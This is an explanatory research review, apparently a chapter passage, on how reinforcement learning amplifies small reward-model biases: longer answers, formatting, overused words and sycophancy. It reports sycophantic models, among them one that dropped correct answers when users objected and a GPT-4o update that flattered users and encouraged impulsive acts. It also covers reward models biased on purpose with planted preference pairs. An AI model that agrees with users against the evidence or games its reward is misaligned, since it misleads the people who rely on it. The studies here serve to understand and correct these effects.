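An ideal optimizer would have divided the gain more evenly. Suppose the reward for a given prompt is the sum of a part that depends on length and an unrelated remainder, and both follow bell curves. The optimal policy reweights answers by exp(r/λ), which raises the average of each part by its variance divided by λ. The two parts therefore contribute to the gain in proportion to their variances, and about 48 percent should come from the remainder. Best-of-N divides its gain in the same proportions, so the split doesn't depend on the strength of optimization.

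| | Expected share of gain at fixed length | Measured, standard PPO | Measured, tighter KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 48% | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 55% | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 70% | 53% | 57% |

Length accounted for more than its share in all three cases. The assumptions are rough, since a policy can write answers far longer than any of its initial ones, while the remainder may have an upper limit. Still, the shortfall on WebGPT is too large for a slightly wrong curve to explain.

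On the easy-behavior reading, the policy could raise its reward on every prompt by writing more, and had no comparably simple way to raise the part of the reward that didn't depend on length. But that part may also have contained nothing the policy could learn. Best-of-N can always increase it by picking high-scoring answers, but a policy can learn to increase it only if it depends on something that recurs across prompts.

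Most of the evidence suggests that the WebGPT comparisons offered little to learn apart from length. When the data was balanced so that length no longer predicted which answer was preferred, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. In the runs with a length penalty, the policy also failed to increase its reward in any other way. But training with the artificial pairs produced a reward model that was just as accurate and relied much less on length, so the comparisons must have contained some other usable information that standard reward-model training had mostly missed.

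The Stack results show that RL can learn from what remains of the reward signal after length is balanced, if anything useful remains. The balanced reward model was still right 61.9 percent of the time, and the policy trained on it improved while its answers became shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may offer other easy features, so this result doesn't refute the easy-behavior reading, but it does show that PPO can improve these policies without lengthening their answers.

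RLCD gives the easy-behavior reading its best support. The reward model was right 80 percent of the time, compared with the 63 percent available from length alone, so it had clearly learned something besides length. Yet the policy made only about a fifth to a quarter of its gain at a fixed length. Even here, the reward model may have learned to recognize deliberately unhelpful replies. That would raise its accuracy on the test pairs but would hardly help it tell rollouts apart, because an ordinary policy rarely writes such replies.

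The runs were also short, with at most 200 updates of 64 rollouts, so each policy learned from no more than 12,800 responses. A feature that takes a different form on every topic would have had very few rollouts per form. A direct test would be to show people pairs of equally long answers with very different rewards. If people preferred the answers with higher rewards, the remainder would contain quality that RL had missed.

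### Can the algorithm lengthen answers by itself?

Answers could also grow because of how the algorithm computes its updates, even if the reward does not favor length. Most of the evidence comes from training on mathematics, where the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace one such effect to GRPO. The algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens, so each token receives a push of

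advantage / length

Suppose a 200-token answer and a 2,000-token answer are both wrong, and each has an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token in the short answer a push of −0.005 and each token in the long one a push of −0.0005. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token, and wrong answers tend to lengthen. When answers are right, dividing by length gives short ones a stronger push per token, which favors brevity.

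Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by length. Under both, answers became longer as the reward rose. When progress slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the spread of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) agrees with the predicted direction. On 100 school-level problems, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after it, while right answers stayed at 212.

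In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation. They point out that a longer answer also has more tokens whose probabilities training adjusts, so dividing by length doesn't simply shrink the answer's total effect. They emphasize that when an answer has a negative advantage, training makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends the response, and later answers get longer.

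They also analyze PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each token. In a common setting, the influence of the final reward fades by 5 percent with each token back from the end, so its total influence amounts to about 1/0.05, or 20 tokens' worth. Averaged over a response of T tokens, the loss that PPO minimizes is then roughly

−20R / T

where R is the final reward minus the network's last estimate of it. If R is negative, the loss is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer. If R is positive, shorter responses have the lower loss.

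To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received the same reward, −0.5, so length did not affect reward. Responses still grew longer as the loss fell. The loss fell partly because the formula divides by T, but differences in reward cannot explain the growth in length. The test covered only four problems, however, and according to the formula, the effect will fade once the second network learns to predict −0.5.

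Separating the effects of the loss and the reward in ordinary training requires changing each while keeping the other fixed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. When the researchers changed only the loss function, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a related algorithm that accepts or discards updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. They then kept GSPO and changed only the training problems. Answers shrank on the original set but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems that call for more reasoning, presumably because long answers were now more often right. So either the loss or the reward can determine whether answers grow or shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider GRPO's own length bias minor because its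 effects on right and wrong answers roughly balance.

Without such controls, the cause is hard to identify. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose answers kept getting longer, even on easy questions that it already got right on the first try. The paper attributes this to a loss that gives long responses more total weight. But longer reasoning may have earned reward on the hard questions, and this tendency may have carried over to the easy ones.

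The loss could also have contributed to the growth that Singhal and colleagues measured. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used. But the reward was probably the main cause. With the same PPO setup, Stack answers became shorter than the starting policy's once the reward model no longer favored length. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy to be harmless, using a reward model whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and the policy's answers did not grow. WebGPT answers still grew from 100 to 164 tokens under direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without rollouts or PPO's loss.

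The long answers of RLHF models are therefore reasonable evidence that RL responds to what a reward favors. When reasoning models train on right-or-wrong rewards, their answers also grow longer, but this is much weaker evidence about the effect of small reward gaps, because some of that growth may occur without any gap.

### Removing length from the reward

*ODIN* (2024) presents a reward model with two outputs. Training fits their sum to the raters' choices, while an added loss term pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and runs RL on the other.

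In the test data, the longer answer won 66 percent of pairs. Discarding the length output reduced a rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, but lowered the reward model's accuracy only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Eight students compared answers from policies with similar average lengths and preferred those from the policies trained with ODIN. In automated comparisons, ODIN's advantage held under both PPO and ReMax, an algorithm whose objective does not divide by length.

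The reward model was still much more accurate when the longer answer was the better one. Its accuracy was 82 percent on those pairs and 45 percent on pairs in which the shorter answer was better, compared with 87 and 39 percent for an ordinary reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, narrowed this gap further. They found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, more slowly among medium ones and erratically among long ones. They trained a small network to predict reward from length alone, and then trained the reward model so that its rewards were uncorrelated with those predictions. Accuracy fell from 80 to 71 percent when the longer answer was better and rose from 59 to 67 percent when the shorter one was, while overall accuracy fell by about two points.

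Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They had a model rewrite answers to vary the length while preserving the meaning, and to vary the content while preserving the length. If a reward model's preference flipped in most comparisons when only length changed, they added corrected pairs to its training data. The policy's answers then became more concise.

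Part of the remaining imbalance in *ODIN* may arise because it measures correlation over pooled answers to different prompts, while RL compares answers to the same prompt. The two correlations can differ. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier correction that cut the average pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

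The correlation of 0.10 is far below the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Squared, 0.10 is 0.01, so length accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt. Correlations for the four recent reward models ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Better reward models may not be the only reason for the difference. The fifth model, an older one built on DeBERTa, has a strong length bias by other measures but reached only 0.17 here. Fein and colleagues also used different prompts and took their answers from a different policy.

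Some developers have overcorrected for length bias, and their reward models now penalize length on some kinds of prompt while still favoring it on others. For a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues prepared a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a wordy right answer almost three times as long. The DeBERTa model scored the right answer above the wrong one 50 percent of the time when the right answer was concise and 84 percent when it was wordy. All four recent models did worse when the right answer was wordy, and the accuracy of one from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81 to 56 percent. On the varied prompts of a standard benchmark, though, the same four models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

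In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty during RL shortened answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate. Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations separately for wordy and concise correct answers, took the difference as a direction that represents length, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. A version of the edit fitted to general prompts reduced the average correlation between length and score for answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. When they used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The whole improvement came from the DeBERTa model, while accuracy with the four recent models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

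## What happened with sycophancy?

A language model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's stated view despite evidence against it. Sycophancy differs from flattery and from ordinary error. A model can overpraise a poem without endorsing a false claim, and a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may not know better. But if it answers Canberra until the user suggests Sydney, the suggestion caused the mistake. Researchers therefore ask the same question with and without the user's view. They also check whether the user is right, because agreeing with a correct user is not a fault. For this reason, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measure only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

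In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" more broadly, to mean any unwanted attempt to win approval. They tested four kinds.

| Kind | What the user does | Sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Mentions liking or disliking a text | Praise or criticism that shifts to match |
| Challenge | Objects to a correct answer without giving a reason | The model drops the answer |
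| Answer | Tentatively suggests a wrong answer | The model adopts it |
| Mimicry | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | The model repeats the error, though it can name the right poet |

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions where the user challenged it.

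### How much do raters favor agreement?

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward split into parts, so αᵢ is the reward gap for feature i when all the other features are equal.

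The formula predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, an ideal optimizer given that gap would raise the share of responses with the feature from 10 percent to 98 percent.

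But the raters also favored truthful responses. Compared with a correction, a response that endorses a user's false belief gains the α for matching the user and loses the α for truthfulness. The net gap is the difference between these two small numbers, and it could be positive or negative.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how strongly each response in three datasets validated the user's claim, and found a similar mixture. Raters chose the more validating response about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties, in hh-rlhf and in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote between two models' answers. The figure was about 52 percent in Community Alignment, which draws its annotators from five countries. The preference in the first two datasets is about as strong as the one for longer answers in the Stack data. But much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. When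 users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in hh-rlhf, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won.

### What did optimization do?

Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N to the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on the hh-rlhf comparisons. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N increased, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, but less than they could have, because the same reward model picked less sycophantic responses when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthfulness.

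Sharma and colleagues report that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's RL training, but answer sycophancy did not. In a second RL run with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy, the kind closest to flattery, rose in both runs. If RL had amplified a general preference for agreement, we would expect all three to rise together.

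Mimicry is puzzling because it fell under best-of-N and rose under RL with the same reward model. The two procedures started from different models, which may fully explain the difference. It may also arise because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt separately, whereas RL changes weights that all prompts share. A policy that earns reward by going along with users on some prompts may then go along with a user who credits a poem to the wrong poet, even if the reward model would score a correction higher.

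The quality of the correction also matters. In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the Claude 2 reward model scored two responses, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user. The agreeing response scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the agreeing response still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95 percent figure therefore reflects a preference for detail at least as much as a preference for agreement. The test also favored the agreeing response, because the researchers had picked it as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples.

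### How sycophantic were models before RL?

Whether RL amplified sycophancy depends on how much was there before, and Sharma and colleagues noted that some was present before RL began. Perez and colleagues had already reported this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their test, a user gives a short biography that reveals a political, philosophical or research opinion, then asks the model to choose between two positions. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already sided with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A later rerun of the questions about research opinions on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy, so the result may depend on the model.

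In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion test on three open models at successive stages of training. A score of 50 percent means the model agreed and disagreed equally often.

| | Pretrained | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
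| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues also ran a test of pushback on factual answers and a test of social advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. They conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

Preference training may have played a larger role than those figures suggest. Percentages have little room to rise near 100, and the amplification formula works in odds. Training on example answers multiplied Tülu's odds of agreeing by about 2.2, and preference training multiplied them by another 2.1. Many of the example answers also came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training. The preference stage used DPO or a closely related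 method for all three models, so the comparison does not test RL on fresh rollouts.

OLMo's largest increase in sycophancy, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. If those rewards did not depend on the user's opinions, agreement with the user must have increased as a side effect, perhaps because it occurred alongside something that did earn reward.

Most of the opinions in this test have no correct answer, so agreeing with them isn't sycophancy in the strict sense. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers to compare 13 versions of models from five lineages. They found one behavior that was already present in pretrained models and another that increased with later training. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, every pretrained model shifted toward it, and shifted more if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable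 stranger. When the user objected after the model had answered, the three pretrained models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version abandoned them more often than its pretrained parent. In the Tülu lineage, this tendency was strongest after training on example answers and weakened during preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

In the pushback test by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, pretrained models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time. The researchers let models answer freely and challenged them with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The two results may therefore not conflict, but they make the baseline for this kind of sycophancy uncertain.

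Counting changed answers can also fail to show how much weight a model gives the user's claim. Yao and colleagues measured the correct answer's log-odds lead over the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed. The answer changes only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Post-training typically made the lead of a model's preferred answer two to twenty times larger, so a released model may change fewer answers than the pretrained model it came from while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

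### A reward gap that changes sign

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was slightly larger for challenges than for suggestions, and similar across datasets and reward models.

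On most prompts, then, these reward models favored the correction. An average over all prompts can hide both the large positive gaps and the large negative ones. Suppose that agreement gets 0.6 more reward than correction on 35 percent of prompts and 0.3 less on the other 65 percent, so the average gap is only 0.015. Suppose also that the policy starts out agreeing 30 percent of the time on every prompt, and that λ is 0.3. If the policy cannot distinguish the two groups of prompts, the optimal policy agrees about 31 percent of the time. If it can, the optimal policy agrees 76 percent of the time in the first group and 14 percent in the second, or 35 percent overall. Someone who knew only the average gap might conclude that RL had responded to a difference of 0.015, when it had responded to gaps 20 to 40 times larger.

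Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N. As N grew, the selected responses agreed more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on prompts where correction scored higher. Best-of-N partly guarantees this result, but the researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's responses, so the experiment shows that a gap found with one model can predict the direction of change in another.

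The model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than its counterpart from before RL. This is surprising if the reward favored correction on most of them. The reward may have favored agreement by larger margins than it favored correction, or the policy's own responses may have differed from those written on request. Training on other prompts may also have rewarded agreement, and the habit may have carried over. It would help to measure the PPO model's change separately on prompts where the reward favored agreement and prompts where it favored correction. If agreement increased only on the first group, RL was following fairly fine distinctions between prompts, but if it increased on both, RL had taught the policy a general habit of agreeing.

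Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled RL experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, and a language model judged its responses using written rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Each value had one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. The rubric emphasizing social harmony, for example, favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

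After 10 steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common with the emphasized rubrics than with the opposite ones. The difference grew to 1.07 points by step 250 and 2.95 points by step 1,000, when the rates were 39.9 and 36.9 percent. By then the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were positive and others negative. A consistent incentive had a growing effect, as the theory predicts, but even rubrics chosen to encourage agreement changed behavior only modestly. We can't judge whether 3 points is a large response without knowing how much more reward agreeing rollouts earned than correcting ones, which we can't infer from a rubric's wording.

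### The GPT-4o update

The most public case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

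OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller explanation. The update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

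When two reward signals favor opposite behaviors, a modest change in their weights can reverse the result. Suppose agreement scores 0.1 lower than correction on the primary signal but 0.3 higher on user feedback. The combined gap is −0.02 with weights of 80 and 20 percent, and +0.02 with weights of 70 and 30 percent. At λ = 0.04, a policy that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 30 percent of the time would end at about 21 percent in the first case and 41 percent in the second.

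These numbers are invented. OpenAI's two accounts do not include the real weights, the reward gap for agreement, or how often the model endorsed false views before and after the update. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

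OpenAI also didn't separate the effects of the individual changes, and memory can affect agreement without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The GPT-4o episode shows that a model can become conspicuously sycophantic after its developer changes the reward, but it provides no evidence that the change was small.

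### Is agreement an easy behavior?

A policy can write longer answers without understanding the prompt, but to agree with a user, it has to work out what the user believes, which the prompt may only imply. The same sentence can endorse one user's view and correct another's, so agreement depends on the relation between the prompt and the response. When RL amplifies agreement, it is therefore amplifying more than surface style. This somewhat supports the fine-resolution reading.

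Reward models also seem to represent agreement in a more complicated way than length. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then had the user suggest a wrong one. Across five reward models, the wrong answer then scored highest 24 to 63 percent of the time. The kind of edit that had reduced length bias could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

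The policy, however, may need only a simple adjustment to agree more often. Pretraining has already taught models to notice a claim in the prompt and shift toward it. Yang and colleagues found an internal direction associated with sycophancy and added it to the activations at one layer. On 20 varied prompts, the average sycophancy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, and the responses stayed coherent. In OLMo 3 it rose only from 27 to 28. In two of the three models, one internal change increased agreement across unrelated topics, much as a lower chance of stopping lengthens answers to almost any question. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this, since new instructions in the system prompt mitigated much of the problem before the rollback.

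Ease alone doesn't explain why RL would increase agreement. Subtracting the same direction lowered the average score in all three models, so a policy could as easily learn to agree less. Which way it moves may depend on how often users in the training prompts are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that training on a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. If the policy can adjust only its overall tendency to agree, it will agree more with mistaken users when the reward for agreeing with correct ones is large enough, even if the reward model scores corrections higher whenever a user is wrong. To avoid this, the policy must tell true claims from false ones, which takes knowledge of each subject.

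## What do verbal tics and formatting habits add?

Some verbal tics and formatting habits are rare before RL begins, so they can be used to test whether RL amplifies rare behavior as well as common behavior, such as long answers and agreement with the user. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so the evidence comes mainly from one company's investigation of its own models and from experiments on smaller open models.

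### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common.

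The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found its main source. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful mentor who avoids self-seriousness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin," so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of this difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI took the policy's own outputs from RL and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

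OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A single change to the policy that applied across prompts would have this effect. For example, if training tripled the odds of mentioning goblins everywhere, the share of responses that mention them might rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent without it.

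OpenAI reports how often the gap was positive but not how large it was. If the gaps across datasets follow a bell curve, a positive share of 76.2 percent means that the average gap is about 0.7 times their standard deviation. That standard deviation could be much smaller or much larger than the reward spread σ. OpenAI doesn't report σ, the number of datasets, the word's initial frequency or the number of rollouts.

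OpenAI mentions the size of the bias only once, saying it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures. If that is accurate, the goblins may show RL responding to a large gap in reward. A large gap would not be surprising, because the Nerdy reward was meant to favor playful answers. According to OpenAI, it rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain goblins. The word may then have spread because it appeared in playful answers, as the traits studied by Soubki and colleagues spread because they appeared in correct ones.

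### Reward or reuse?

OpenAI describes a second way the habit could grow. Developers often reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. Once RL had made the word "goblin" more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became SFT examples, and training on them made the word more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

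Imitation alone doesn't usually make a habit stronger. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen3 and Llama 3 models were trained on the outputs of earlier generations. Traits typically did not grow, because each model copied the previous one imperfectly. But the paper warns that repeated training on feedback that consistently rewards a trait can easily amplify it.

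Selecting which outputs to reuse as training data has a similar effect to rewarding them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining on selected outputs raises the average of the reward used to select them. Suppose a filter keeps responses with goblins 20 percent more often than responses without them. If each new model copies the selected data faithfully, the odds of a goblin rise by a factor of 1.2 per round, or about 2.5 after five rounds. OpenAI doesn't explain how it selected the outputs it reused. If it kept those with high rewards, reusing them effectively applied the same reward again.

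Reuse can also help later RL amplify a feature by raising its initial frequency. By the earlier calculation, a feature found in 1 percent of responses needs about a hundredth as many rollouts as one found in 0.01 percent. A habit could therefore spread over several generations of models even if no single training run could have amplified it from its original frequency.

Only the effect of the reward is evidence about the resolution of RL. The most relevant evidence is the rise in creature mentions that OpenAI tracked during training, because comparisons between released models mix the effect of the reward with the effects of reused outputs and everything else that changed. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, as we would expect, since most of them came from that personality. But GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4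 did. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward, the reused outputs or both may be responsible. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, a decline in later models won't show which mattered more.

### Planting a preference for bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to favor bold text and lists, then measured how the policy changed. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses, and removed those containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same response without it.

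When these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the reward model scored the bold version of a response above the plain version 88 percent of the time, up from 57.5 percent without them. For lists, the same proportion of added pairs raised the figure from 51 to 77.5 percent.

The amount of biased data was small, but the formatted response won in every added pair, and after the removals those pairs were the only direct evidence about formatting in the data. The percentages also don't measure how much higher the reward was. A reward model that always gave bold text an extra 0.01 would score the bold version higher 100 percent of the time.

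Ordinary preference data matches the puzzle more closely. Zhang and colleagues examined 700,000 pairs in which 2.40 percent of preferred responses and 1.74 percent of rejected ones contained bold text. A reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher in 95.5 percent of test pairs. As with length, a modest difference in the data became a very consistent one in the reward model before any RL.

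For their main training runs, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained with 0.7 percent bold pairs and 1.4 percent list pairs, about 2 percent planted data in total. The starting policy was a version of Llama-3-8B whose only post-training was SFT. They compared PPO with two forms of DPO. In the offline form, the starting policy wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. In the iterative form, they split the prompts into three rounds and drew new responses from the updated policy in each round.

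| | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of lists by only 3.4. Yet the reward model scored the formatted version higher at similar rates, 83 percent of the time for bold text and 80 percent for lists. Bold text may have raised the score by more than lists did. Zhang and colleagues used twice as many list pairs because the preference for bold text otherwise dominated. Bold text may also be easier to add, since a list needs several items.

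After its first round of 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all 60,000. The later rounds added much more, probably in part because more of the groups of five responses contained any bold text, up from only about 2 percent at first. Each round also measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further.

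Best-of-N had a much smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-it, a model that already used a lot of formatting. Choosing the best of up to 256 responses with the same reward model raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. Both odds rose by a factor of about 1.4. The training runs started from a different model, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but the small increase fits the earlier calculation that best-of-N amplifies a given gap much less than RL can.

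The planted pairs may not account for the whole increase in bold text and lists in the training runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model trained without planted pairs only on Llama-3-8B-it, and DPO still made both more common. They also cite two models that other groups trained from the same SFT model, with reward models trained on more preference data. One used bold text in 41.5 percent of responses and the other in 7.85 percent. Bold text can therefore become common even when no one has planted a preference for it, but how common varies greatly with the reward model and the training method.

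Zhang and colleagues argue that RL exploits formatting because it is easier to change than quality. Their iterative run fits this explanation, since scores on two mathematics tests rose only from 76.9 to 80.5 percent and from 30.0 to 30.7 percent, and a coding score fell slightly. But the training prompts were general requests, and the researchers didn't measure how much more reward a correct solution earned than a wrong one. Unless formatting and correctness had equal reward gaps, the run can't show that ease of change was the cause.

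### Overused words

Released models also use certain words far more often than people do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human preferences could be the cause. They had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, one before and one after instruction and preference training, complete the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 figure reflects only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

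They then generated pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of similar length, one with many of the words whose use had increased and one with few. Because "delve" had become notorious, they excluded abstracts containing it or any of 20 other well-known examples. They recruited 400 people from countries where developers often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs after removing careless participants. The raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

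Juzek and Ward propose that training turns such slight preferences into obvious habits. This preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. With that gap and a KL coefficient of 0.04, an ideal optimizer would multiply the odds of the preferred style by about 11.

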